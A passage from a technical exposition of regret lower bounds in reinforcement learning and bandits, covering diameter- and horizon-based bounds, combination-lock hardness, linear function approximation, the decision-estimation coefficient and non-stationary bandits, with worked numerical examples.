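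Unlike the Lai–Robbins theorem, this one doesn't assume consistency, and it holds at a fixed horizon. Auer and his co-authors also introduced an algorithm, Exp3, with regret of at most $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$, which is about 6,800 in the example. Exp3 draws arms at random and favours those with low estimated losses. It divides each loss it sees by the probability of choosing that arm, to correct for how rarely it tries the arm. Audibert and Bubeck removed the logarithmic factor in 2009, which showed that the lower bound's rate is the best possible. Both guarantees hold even if an adversary fixes all the rewards in advance, whereas the lower bound needs only arms with fixed averages, so such an adversary can raise worst-case regret by at most a constant factor.

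Now suppose patients come in $S$ recognisable types, each with its own best treatment. The doctor then faces $S$ separate bandit problems, a setting known as a *contextual bandit*. If each type accounts for $T/S$ of the patients, the bounds add up to order $S\sqrt{KT/S}=\sqrt{SKT}$.

### Diameter

Patients of every type come to the doctor without any effort on her part. In an MDP, an agent that wants to learn about a state first has to get there. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how long this can take by the *diameter*. For each ordered pair of states, take the policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. The diameter D is the largest of these averages:

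$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under policy } \pi\big]$$

Their oracle earns the highest possible long-run average reward, $\rho^*$, and regret is $T\rho^*$ minus the agent's total reward. It therefore includes everything the agent loses on its way back from a bad state. For rewards between 0 and 1, their theorem states that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least

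$$0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$$

on some MDP with S states, A actions in each state and diameter D. The theorem requires S and A to be at least 10, D at least $20\log_A S$, and T at least $DSA$.

The hard environment in the proof consists of about $S/2$ pairs of states, each with one state of reward 0 and one of reward 1. In a reward-1 state, every action returns the agent to the paired reward-0 state with probability $4/D$. A tree of paths connects the reward-0 states, and about half of the actions are for moving around it. The other actions in a reward-0 state lead to the paired reward-1 state with probability $4/D$, except for a single good action in the whole environment, which has a slightly higher probability. The good action is therefore one of about $SA/4$ candidates.

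With ten states, ten actions and a diameter of 100, there are 20 candidates. The agent takes 25 steps on average to reach a rich state and stays there for another 25, so in a million steps it makes about 20,000 trips, or 1,000 per candidate. A larger diameter gives the agent fewer trips to learn from but makes each one worth more. With about $T/D$ trips and $SA$ candidates, the bandit bound gives a regret of order $\sqrt{SAT/D}$ trips. Each trip is worth about $D$ steps of reward, so the total regret is of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$.

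The theorem's formula gives 1,500 for these numbers, but its constant seems too large, since an agent that never looked for the good action would lose only about 1,100. The last line of the proof, which has $D/4$ and the 20 candidates where the theorem has $D$ and $SA$, gives only about 335. The error does not affect the rate. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an explicit finite-horizon bound for every algorithm, over all MDPs with diameter at most $D$.

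Jaksch and his co-authors also give an algorithm, UCRL2, which keeps a set of MDPs that fit the data and follows the best policy for the most favourable of them. Its regret is of order $DS\sqrt{AT\ln T}$, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{DS}$. In the example, its 95% guarantee falls below T, the most the agent could lose, only after about 340 billion steps.

### What a finite diameter assumes

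The diameter D is finite only if the agent can get from every state to every other, so assuming a finite diameter rules out permanent mistakes. If an action can take the agent somewhere it cannot return from, D is infinite and both bounds become vacuous. Jaksch and colleagues think a finite diameter is necessary for interesting regret bounds, because exploration can take the agent into a bad part of the environment, and D limits how long it needs to get out.

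UCRL2 also fails if there are states that no policy can reach. It keeps assigning such a state the maximum reward and every action a small probability of leading there, so it may never settle on the best policy.

Later work often replaces the diameter with the *span*, the most that the starting state can change an optimal agent's total reward. The span is never larger than the diameter. A region that takes a thousand steps to reach but contains nothing valuable can greatly increase the diameter while barely increasing the span. The span can also be finite when some states are unreachable.

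Another way to avoid the assumption is to measure regret from the states the agent actually visits. For this kind of regret, Ma and Lee cite a lower bound of order $\sqrt{SAT}/(1-\gamma)^{1.5}$, where the discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step ahead relative to an immediate one. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The bound does not depend on the diameter, but large losses can go uncounted. Jaksch and colleagues point out that with γ = 0 an agent has zero regret if it always takes the highest immediate reward, even if it never moves to the states where the best rewards are.

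### Episodes of fixed length

If the environment returns to its start after every H steps, the agent needs at most 2H steps on average to get from one reachable state to another, so H takes over the role of the diameter. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove that over N episodes, with N at least $HSA$, every algorithm has regret of at least

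$$\frac{1}{48\sqrt6}\sqrt{H^3SAN}$$

on some MDP whose transition probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next. (The theorem has some further conditions on the size of the environment.) Suppose a doctor treats 100,000 patients for 12 weeks each, with ten possible conditions and two treatments, and counts each healthy week as 1. The bound is then about 500 healthy weeks.

In the hard environment, the agent starts in a waiting state and can leave at any time in about the first third of the episode. It then follows a branching path to one of at least S/4 end points and takes one of A actions there. This leads to either a good state or a bad one, where the agent stays until the end. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, but only in the last part of the episode, so waiting does not reduce the total reward. The two states are equally likely except under exactly one combination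 of leaving time, end point and action, which makes the good state slightly more likely. In the 12-week example there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations.

Each factor in the bound comes from one part of this construction. The number of combinations is of order $HSA$, and a bandit with that many arms and $N$ pulls has regret of order $\sqrt{HSAN}$. Reaching the good state earns a reward of order $H$, which multiplies the regret by $H$ and gives $\sqrt{H^3SAN}$. If transitions are the same at every step, the agent doesn't have to learn when to leave, and the bound falls to order $\sqrt{H^2SAN}$. Since there are $T=HN$ steps in total, this equals $\sqrt{HSAT}$, which is the diameter bound with $H$ in place of $D$.

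This argument requires the path to the end points to take up at most about a third of the episode. With longer paths, the bound becomes exponential in H.

### Which costs are unavoidable, and for which algorithms

If every known algorithm pays some cost, it may still be avoidable. The dependence on episode length is an example. Suppose we scale rewards so that their total in an episode never exceeds 1, and transitions are the same at every step. Dividing $\sqrt{H^2SAN}$ by H leaves a lower bound of order $\sqrt{SAN}$, the same as for a contextual bandit. Earlier algorithms either had an extra factor that grew with ln H or depended much more strongly on the number of states. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, prove an upper bound of order

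$$\sqrt{SAN}+S^8A^3$$

up to logarithmic factors that don't involve H. Given enough episodes, planning over a long sequence of steps therefore adds almost nothing to worst-case regret in this setting. "Enough" can be a very large number, though. With ten states and two actions the second term is 800 million, and the guarantee is empty until there are more episodes than that. A factor of $\sqrt H$ is still unavoidable when transitions vary from step to step, since the number of probabilities to learn then grows with H.

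Regret also depends on what the agent knows in advance. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, study the terms in a regret bound that grow at most logarithmically with T. An agent that knows the span can keep these terms to order $\text{span}\cdot S^2A$. Without that knowledge, no algorithm can get them below order $\text{span}^2\cdot SA$. For a span of 100, ten states and ten actions, these are about 100,000 and 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. More computation can't lower the second figure, but telling the agent the span could remove most of this regret.

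These terms can determine whether a guarantee is useful in practice. The first computationally efficient algorithm with the optimal rate, from Boone and Zhang in 2024, is guaranteed to reach that rate in an environment of this size only after about $10^{80}$ steps. The algorithm of Zamir and colleagues needs about $10^8$, even without knowing the span. In a deterministic environment, its regret hardly grows with T. All of the hard environments described above rely on chance to hide the better action.

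Other lower bounds apply only to algorithms that explore in a particular way. When there are too many states to learn each one separately, an agent can use *function approximation*, estimating values or dynamics with a formula that has few parameters. In a *linear MDP*, a known list of $d$ numbers describes each state-action pair, and the transition probabilities are a linear function of these numbers. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) proves three bounds for this setting. Here $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest positive loss from choosing a wrong action in any state.

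| Kind of bound | Algorithms it covers | Order of the regret |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | LSVI-UCB++ | $d^2H^3/\Delta_{\min}$, plus $d^6H^5$ |
| Lower | A class of optimistic algorithms | $d^2H^3/\Delta_{\min}$ |
| Lower | All algorithms | $dH^3\ln N/\Delta_{\min}$ |

The upper bound omits logarithmic factors. Throughout learning, the optimistic algorithms in the second row, such as LSVI-UCB++, add a bonus to each estimated value in proportion to their uncertainty about that state-action pair. The proof of their lower bound uses an environment where they must either keep choosing worse actions or accurately estimate many unknown features of the transitions. The proof for all algorithms instead applies the two-hospital argument to pairs of linear MDPs.

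The match between the first two rows shows only that a sharper analysis of LSVI-UCB++ can't improve the main term by more than logarithmic factors. It doesn't show that every algorithm for linear MDPs must have $d^2H^3/\Delta_{\min}$ regret. With $d=100$ and a million episodes, $d^2$ is 10,000 and $d\ln N$ is about 1,400, so an algorithm that explores differently might have about a seventh of the regret, constants aside. Zhang and colleagues don't provide such an algorithm or rule one out.

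Both lower bounds contain the factor $H^3$, so no algorithm can avoid it. The best earlier lower bound for all algorithms, from 2021, was only of order $dH/\Delta_{\min}$, which left open whether the higher powers of $H$ in the upper bounds were due to weaknesses in the algorithms.

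## Environments where exploration takes exponentially many tries

Lower bounds for finite MDPs grow as powers of the number of states, so they are exponential when the number of states is. The standard example is a *combination lock*, an environment in which an agent takes H steps, chooses one of A actions at each step, and gets a reward only if every choice is right. A six-digit code has H = 6 and A = 10, so there are a million possible codes. An agent that sees only whether the lock opens, and never enters the same code twice, needs about 500,000 tries on average. If the lock clicks after each correct digit, the agent can find the digits one at a time and needs at most 60 tries. A seventh digit would multiply the average without clicks by ten, but add only ten tries to the maximum with clicks.

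If the silent lock's code is set at random, no algorithm can open it faster, on average, than trying the codes one by one. Every try gets the same response until the lock opens, so failed tries don't help the agent choose among the remaining codes. The probability that the agent has found the right code after trying n different ones is n in a million, whatever order it tries them in. If each failed try loses a reward of 1, expected regret rises to about 500,000 before it levels off.

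An MDP for the silent lock must have a separate state for every partial code. That makes 111,111 states with ten actions each, or about 1.1 million state-action pairs. The clicking lock needs at most two states per step, one for codes that are right so far and one for those that already contain a mistake. A bound that is polynomial in the number of states is therefore small for the clicking lock and very large for the silent one.

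### Random exploration when progress is visible

An agent can also fail on the clicking lock, if it explores at random.

| Method | Silent lock | Clicking lock |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 1,000,000 tries on average | 1,000,000 tries on average |
| Systematic search | 500,000 tries on average | 60 tries at most |

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes a lock of this kind with two actions per step. The good action moves the agent one state along a chain, and the bad action sends it to a dead end. An agent that picks actions at random reaches the end of the chain with probability $2^{-H}$, so it needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes to get there. Following the best policy found so far and occasionally acting at random is no better, because every policy looks equally bad until the first reward. In a bandit problem, the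 same strategy only raises regret from order $\sqrt{T}$ to order $T^{2/3}$.

An optimistic agent on the chain returns to the farthest state it has reached and tries something new there, which takes a number of episodes polynomial in H. An agent that needs exponentially many episodes on a clicking lock is therefore using a poor algorithm, and a better one would avoid this, whereas on a silent lock the environment itself makes exponentially many episodes necessary.

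In experiments with neural networks, the method of exploration strongly affects whether an agent solves a visible lock. *PC-PG* (2020) used an especially hard version with ten actions per step, in which the agent's first move takes it into one of two locks and every correct step incurs a small penalty. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded about half the time when given a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The bonus led the agent to the end of one lock, but the agent also had to explore the other. In *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021), where the agent's observations also contain irrelevant changes, PPO with the same kind of bonus solved locks of 5 and 10 steps, while an algorithm designed for the problem solved every length tested.

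Random exploration can be enough if the tasks come in a good order. *TorsionNet* (2020) considers a series of two-action locks, each one step longer than the last. An agent that has solved one lock has only one new step to find in the next, so random exploration needs on the order of $AT^3$ samples to work through locks of length 1 to $T$, where $A$ is the number of actions. Starting with the longest lock takes on the order of $2^T$ samples. For $T = 20$, that is about a million samples, compared with 16,000 for the whole series, ignoring constants and logarithms. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) gives several other properties of an environment that limit how many samples random exploration needs.

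### Why good features may not help

Function approximation lets an agent generalise from states it has visited to states it hasn't. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose the agent has a list of $d$ numbers, called *features*, for each state-action pair, and that $Q^*$ is a linear function of them:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\langle\theta,\varphi(s,a)\rangle$$

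The agent knows the features $\varphi$ but not the $d$ weights in $\theta$. If it could observe noisy values of $Q^*$ for a suitable range of features, linear regression would recover the weights from a number of examples polynomial in $d$, regardless of the number of states. This possibility motivated function approximation. But in an episode the agent observes only the rewards of its own actions, and these match $Q^*$ only if every later action was optimal.

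The lower bounds also rely on the fact that a $d$-dimensional space can hold exponentially many (in $d$) nearly perpendicular vectors. At most $d$ unit vectors can be mutually perpendicular, but about $\exp(\gamma^2d/8)$ can fit if their pairwise inner products can range from $-\gamma$ to $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, about 11,000 dimensions are enough for a million vectors, and 16,600 for a billion.

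*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) uses such vectors to build a silent lock whose features look informative. The agent moves down a binary tree, turning left or right at each level, and exactly one end point has a reward of 1. Each end point has its own nearly perpendicular feature vector. If θ is the rewarding end point's vector, the linear formula gives 1 there and between −0.1 and 0.1 at every other end point, so it predicts $Q^*$ to within 0.1. But neither the features nor the map of the tree depends on where the reward is, so knowing them doesn't help the agent find it.

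In their theorem, δ is the approximation error, which must be at least of order $\sqrt{H/d}$. An algorithm that finds a policy within 1/2 of the optimum with probability 0.9 then needs a number of episodes of at least order

$$\min\{2^H,\ \exp(d\delta^2/16)\}$$

or the number of states, if that is smaller. The bound holds even if the features predict the value of every policy, and not only the best one, to within δ. Nor does it take a contrived choice of features, because random vectors in many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

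Learning a policy directly, without estimating values, can also take exponentially many episodes. If the single feature of a move is +1 for left and −1 for right, the correct path is a list of signs, one per level, and a policy with one weight per level can follow it exactly. A teacher who pointed out the correct move at each level would reveal the whole list in one episode. Without a teacher, each failed episode rules out only one of exponentially many lists. Du and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed stays exponential even when a linear rule separates good actions from bad ones by a clear margin.

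### Exactly linear values

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, constructed environments that are hard even though $Q^*$ is exactly linear, so the difficulty does not depend on the approximation error of 0.1.

The environment has an exponential number of actions, whose vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the same action is best in every state. Taking the best action gives an immediate reward, with no further reward after it. Any other action gives no reward and moves the agent one level down a tree, or to a dead end if the agent has already used that action. The value of a wrong action is therefore the reward the agent can still get one level down. Because its vector hardly overlaps with that of the best action, the linear formula assigns it only a fraction of the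 best action's value, so values one level down must be correspondingly smaller. When overlaps are at most 0.1, values shrink by a factor of about 4.5 per level.

After 20 levels, the wrong actions at the bottom of the tree give a reward of 1 with a probability of order $10^{-13}$. The agent can find the best action by chance, which with 11,000 features means picking the right one out of a million, or it can collect statistics on rewards that almost never occur. Weisz and colleagues conclude that the number of queries must grow exponentially with either $d$ or $H$. Their bound holds even if the agent can use a simulator to test any action in any state.

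In this environment, the best action is better than the others by at least 1/4 at the start but only by a tiny amount at the bottom. If it were clearly better in every state, an agent with a simulator could find it in polynomially many tries. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that an agent that has to play every episode from the beginning can still need exponentially many tries, even when the best action is clearly better in every state.

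They use equal numbers of states and actions, with a vector for each. Overlaps are at most 1/6, so about 4,000 dimensions are enough for a million actions. In state $i$, a wrong action $j$ takes the agent to state $j$ with probability

$$p=\langle v_i,v_j\rangle+\tfrac13$$

and otherwise ends the episode, in the sense that no more reward is available. Since $p$ is never above 1/2, most episodes end quickly. The best action $a^*$ always ends the episode and pays $\langle v_i,v_{a^*}\rangle+\tfrac13$, which is also the optimal value of state $i$. Each wrong action costs a fee of $p/3$. Its value is therefore

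$$Q^*(i,j)=-\frac p3+p\left(\langle v_j,v_{a^*}\rangle+\frac13\right)=p\,\langle v_j,v_{a^*}\rangle$$

The fee cancels the constant 1/3, leaving a linear function of the unknown vector $v_{a^*}$. (The rules differ slightly when $i=j$.) In every state, the best action is better than any other by at least 1/24.

Neither the fees nor the probabilities depend on which action is best, so an agent can identify the best action only by taking it or by surviving to the last step, where the reward of every action depends on $v_{a^*}$. With H = 20, at most one episode in about 524,000 lasts that long. An agent with a simulator can start at the last step, where the rewards are an exact linear function of $v_{a^*}$ and about 4,000 observations determine $v_{a^*}$. Being able to start from a chosen state can therefore reduce the number of tries needed from exponential to polynomial.

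Both constructions with exactly linear values need exponentially many actions. Wang and colleagues left open whether the same cost can arise with few.

### Assumptions that restore polynomial cost

An agent can avoid exponentially many tries if it can reset to chosen states, or in some cases if the environment is deterministic. Weisz and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm for fully deterministic environments with exactly linear $Q^*$ that acts suboptimally at most $d$ times, however many episodes it runs. Wang and colleagues prove polynomial bounds for random environments when there is a clear best action and either no policy's losses are concentrated in very rare states or the features have no rare extreme values. Their hard environment violates both alternatives, because almost all the information the agent needs comes from the few episodes that last to the end.

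Small approximation errors can also be harmless. Weisz and colleagues report that if d features predict every policy's value to within δ, an agent with a simulator can get within about $\sqrt d\,\delta$ of the optimum using polynomially many queries. In the binary tree with 11,000 features and an error of 0.1, this bound is about 10, which is uninformative because the total reward is never above 1. The error would have to be well below 0.01 for the guarantee to be useful.

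A stronger assumption is that the dynamics are linear, as in the linear MDPs of the previous section, and that average rewards are also linear in the features. The expected value of the agent's next-step value estimates is then linear in the current features, even if those estimates are wrong. Regression can therefore always fit it, and the agent can learn about the current step without first knowing the optimal values of later steps. Foster and Rakhlin prove that an optimistic algorithm of this kind has regret at most of order $H\sqrt{d^3N}$ over N episodes, up to logarithms, when total rewards are at most 1.

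*Bellman rank* extends this idea to nonlinear functions such as neural networks. Take a candidate value function $Q$ and a policy π. At each step, $Q$ should equal the reward plus its own best value at the next step. The *Bellman error* is the average amount by which it fails to, over the states and actions that π produces:

$$\text{error}_h(\pi,Q)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[Q_h(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_\pi\big[r+\max_{b}Q_{h+1}(s',b)\big]$$

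At step $h$, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives the reward $r$ and moves to state $s'$. The true $Q^*$ has zero Bellman error under every policy. The errors at each step form a table with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate for $Q^*$. The Bellman rank is the highest rank of these tables over all steps. If it is $d$, every row in a table is a combination of at most $d$ of its rows, so $d$ policies per step are enough to expose every wrong candidate.

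The BiLinUCB algorithm takes the candidate with the most optimistic forecast and follows its policy for a batch of episodes. If the forecast was about right, the policy is nearly optimal. If not, the results reveal a Bellman error, and the algorithm discards all candidates that fit the data badly. Foster and Rakhlin show that finding a policy within ε of the optimum takes on the order of

$$\frac{H^4d^2\ln|\mathcal Q|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

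episodes, where $|\mathcal Q|$ is the number of candidates and the formula omits other logarithmic factors. For $d$ = 10, H = 6, a million candidates and ε = 0.1, this is about 180 million, far more than the silent six-digit lock needs. The advantage appears only at longer horizons, because the formula grows as $H^4$ and the number of codes as $10^H$. In the binary tree of Du and colleagues, where each candidate puts the reward at a different end point, the rank is about as large as the number of end points, and the formula is no help.

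Liu and Jia (2026), in *Bellman-Centric Learning*, study a bandit whose rewards depend on the last M actions, and show that the right structure can remove an exponential factor from the regret bound. With ten actions and M = 6, there are a million possible recent histories, and a method that learns each one separately has a regret bound with a factor of $10^{6.5}$, or about 3 million, on its $\sqrt T$ term. Liu and Jia assume that the agent knows how history changes the rewards and lacks only $d$ weights. These weights are the same for every history, so the agent learns something about all the other histories from each reward. Memory then adds a term proportional to $M+1$ to the regret and does not change the $\sqrt T$ term. They also prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithms.

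### A measure for any class of environments

Low Bellman rank and similar conditions are sufficient for efficient exploration, but *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) points out that they aren't necessary in general. In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), Dylan Foster and his co-authors proposed the *decision-estimation coefficient*, a measure that gives a lower bound for any class of environments.

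Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of worlds the agent considers possible, $f^M(\pi)$ the expected reward of policy π in world M, and $\pi_M$ the best policy there. Fix a reference world $\hat M$. The agent chooses probabilities $p$ over policies, and an opponent then chooses a world that looks almost like the reference under those policies. In the version that Foster and Rakhlin use for lower bounds, the coefficient is

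$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\hat M)=\min_p\max_{M}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\big[f^M(\pi_M)-f^M(\pi)\big]\;:\;\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\big[D^2(M(\pi),\hat M(\pi))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}$$

where $M(\pi)$ is the distribution of what the agent sees when it follows π in M. $D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. The coefficient is high if, however the agent divides its tries, there is a world that it can hardly tell from the reference and in which it loses a lot. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=1/(24\sqrt T)$, their proof shows that every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least

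$$\frac18\left(T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon-\frac{\sqrt T}{4}-1\right)$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is the coefficient for the hardest reference world.

For the silent lock, the reference is a broken lock that no code opens. However the agent divides its tries, it tries at least one code with probability at most one in a million. A lock that opens with that code differs from the broken one by at most $2/10^6$ on average, yet the agent loses nearly 1 per try. This difference is within the tolerance up to T = 868, where the formula gives a regret of about 107. Simple counting gives 500,000, so the general theorem's bound is very loose here, but both figures grow in proportion to the number of codes.

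The same theorem covers problems that take exponentially many tries even though each try is a single decision. Suppose a doctor chooses doses of ten drugs at once and knows only that small changes in dose have small effects. With $d$ drugs, regret over $T$ patients is at least of order $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$. For ten drugs, reducing the average loss per patient to 0.1 therefore takes about $10^{12}$ patients, ignoring constants.

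Foster and his co-authors call the coefficient both necessary and sufficient for efficient learning. They prove sufficiency with an algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions, which repeatedly estimates the world from the data and then picks the probabilities that solve a closely related problem. Its regret bound includes a term for estimating the world, which can be as large as the logarithm of the number of possible worlds. The lower bound has no such term. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) improves both bounds, but this difference remains. According to the work on ridge bandits, the lower bounds lack the term because their proofs compare only two worlds at a time. The coefficient usually gives the right dependence on T, but its dependence on the number of unknown parameters can be far from correct.

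### Which of these costs more computation removes

The bounds above count tries and ignore computation. Some problems need few tries but a great deal of computation. Suppose transitions are deterministic, there are only a few actions, and the optimal values of both states and actions are linear in known features. A polynomial number of queries then provides enough information to find a good policy. However, Kane (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no randomized algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless NP = RP. That equality would mean that randomized algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists think is false.

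The proof turns a logical formula into an environment where finding a good policy amounts to finding variable values that make the formula true. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthens the lower bound on running time to exponential in the number of features and the horizon, under a stronger assumption about how hard such formulas are to solve. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) studies the case where linearity holds for only some policies.

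An agent with unlimited computation could solve all of these problems after a polynomial number of tries. But it would still need 500,000 tries on average to open the silent lock, because the code is not in its data.

Weisz and colleagues count queries to a simulator, which can mean either computation or real-world tries. If the simulator is a program on the agent's own computer, exponentially many queries take exponential computing time, but the agent need not try anything in the real world. If the agent can only answer a query by acting, each query is a real try. Liu and Jia's algorithm no longer has to learn about a million histories by experience, but it still has to compute a plan over them. Liu and Jia do this almost exactly when there are few histories, and use numerical approximation or problem-specific shortcuts when there are many.

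### Getting the sequence from someone else

One demonstration of the right code to a lock replaces 500,000 tries. Du and colleagues point out that demonstrations can help this way in other environments too. If an expert's policy is linear in the features, an agent can treat the expert's actions as labelled examples and learn a nearly optimal policy from a polynomial number of them. Their lower bound shows that an agent without the expert can need exponentially many episodes in the same environment.

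A pretrained model can play a similar role if it already tends to choose the right actions. Suppose a model picks each digit correctly half the time, independently of the others. Codes sampled from it open the six-digit silent lock after 64 tries on average, compared with a million for random codes. The number of tries still grows exponentially with the number of steps, reaching about $10^{18}$ at 60 steps. With 99% accuracy per step, 60 steps take about two tries and 1,000 steps about 23,000.

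Foster and Rakhlin note that existing guarantees for policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train neural networks with reinforcement learning, assume that the agent's data already cover the relevant states. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee this coverage. If a model picks the right action at one particular step only once in 10,000 times, it needs at least 10,000 tries on average to succeed, even if it never makes a mistake anywhere else. Foster and Rakhlin expect exploration to remain a fundamental capability, but they consider it unclear what role deliberate exploration will have as AI systems build on pretrained models.

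## Exploration in an environment that keeps changing

The bounds so far assume that average rewards and transition probabilities stay fixed, so whatever an agent learns remains true. If they can change, the doctor's old records gradually become less reliable, and a treatment she gave up on long ago may now be the better one.

*Dynamic regret* compares the agent with an oracle that switches to the best action each time the environment changes. If $\mu_{t,a}$ is the average reward of arm $a$ in round $t$ and $a_t$ is the arm the agent pulls, then

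$$R_{\text{dyn}}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a\mu_{t,a}-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{t,a_t}\Big]$$

Suppose treatments A and B have cure rates of 50% and 60%, and the rates swap halfway through a million patients. The switching oracle cures 600,000 on average, while either treatment alone cures 550,000. An agent that does as well as the best single treatment therefore has a dynamic regret of 50,000.

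Useful bounds need some limit on how much the environment changes. One measure is L, the number of periods between abrupt switches, so L = 1 if nothing changes. Another is the *variation budget* V, which limits the total movement of the average rewards:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_a|\mu_{t+1,a}-\mu_{t,a}|\le V$$

The swap above has L = 2 and a variation of 0.1. If the cure rates instead drift to their new values over 1,000 patients, the variation is still 0.1, but L is about 1,000.

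### The danger of rarely retesting

An agent will see from its rewards if the arm it keeps pulling gets worse, but it can't notice that another arm has improved unless it pulls that arm. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves that a policy with very low regret in an environment that doesn't change retests poor arms too rarely to notice in time when one improves.

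Suppose B always cures 60% of patients, and A cures 50% except perhaps during one stretch, when it cures 70%. If nothing changes, a policy that just attains the Lai–Robbins bound gives A to about 677 of a million patients. Divide the million into 66 blocks of about 15,000, with an average of about ten patients on A in each. If A has improved in a block, each of these patients provides 0.087 nats of evidence for the improvement, or about 0.9 nats in total. By Pinsker's inequality, this is too little to raise A's share of the block above about two thirds. At least about 5,000 patients therefore still get B, with an average loss of 0.1 cures per patient. If the improvement comes in a random block, the expected loss is at least about 500 cures.

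Such a policy also explores less over time, giving A to only about 34 of the last 500,000 patients. If the improvement comes in that half, the same calculation gives a loss of about 5,000 cures.

Giving A to more patients shortens the delay but raises regret if nothing changes. Regret in the fixed world is proportional to the number of patients on A, and the bound for the changed world is inversely proportional to it. Their product therefore has a lower limit:

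$$R_{\text{fixed}}\times R_{\text{changed}}\ge cT$$

For these cure rates, $c$ is about 0.034. (The constant in the published theorem is four times as large, which the proof does not support, but the form of the bound is the same.) With a million patients, the product of the two regrets is at least 34,000, so at least one of them is 184 cures or more.

In general, the larger of the two regrets grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$. In a fixed world, that rate appeared only because the hardest gap shrinks as $T$ grows. Here the gaps stay at ten percentage points, and two switches are enough to produce the same rate. A policy with logarithmic regret in the fixed world, such as UCB, has regret of at least order $T/\ln T$ in the changed world.

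*Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) shows that, when losses have no noise, a single algorithm can still achieve the best worst-case regret rates against both the best single arm and the best sequence of arms. This is compatible with the trade-off because regret of order $\sqrt T$ in a fixed environment allows the agent to retest arms regularly.

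Old data can also mislead an agent that does retest. Garivier and Moulines simulated three arms with success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 over 10,000 rounds. The third arm's rate jumped to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back at round 5,000. Standard UCB responded to the jump quickly, because it had pulled that arm rarely and the arm's uncertainty bonus was still large. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the first arm, because the earlier good results kept the third arm's average high. Variants that use only recent results, or give old ones less weight, recovered much sooner. For a million rounds with two switches, the paper's formula gives a window of about 5,300 recent rounds.

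### Many small changes

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, allow the averages to change in every round, within the budget V. For V between $1/K$ and $T/K$, they prove that every policy has a worst-case dynamic regret of at least

$$C\,(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The proof cuts time into blocks of $n$ rounds. In each block, one arm chosen at random is better than the others by ε, so results from earlier blocks are no help in finding it. If ε is about $\sqrt{K/n}$, the square-root bound for a fixed bandit gives a regret of order $\sqrt{Kn}$ per block. There are $T/n$ blocks, so the total is of order $T\sqrt{K/n}$.

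Shorter blocks increase the total regret, but the variation budget limits how short they can be. Each new draw moves the averages by up to ε, so the total variation is about $(T/n)\sqrt{K/n}$. Setting this equal to V gives blocks of about $K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$ rounds, and substituting that length into the total regret gives the theorem.

For two treatments, a million patients and V = 1, the constants from the earlier bandit proof give blocks of 5,000 patients and an advantage of half a percentage point for the better treatment. Every policy loses at least about 6 cures per block on average, or 1,250 over 200 blocks. If the better treatment never changed, the same proof would give a lower bound of only 88 lost cures. Ignoring constants, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 at a million rounds and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

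If the environment instead has L long periods of length T/L, each with a new hard bandit problem, the lower bounds add up to order $L\sqrt{KT/L}=\sqrt{LKT}$. A few large switches can therefore cause much less regret than many small changes with the same total variation.

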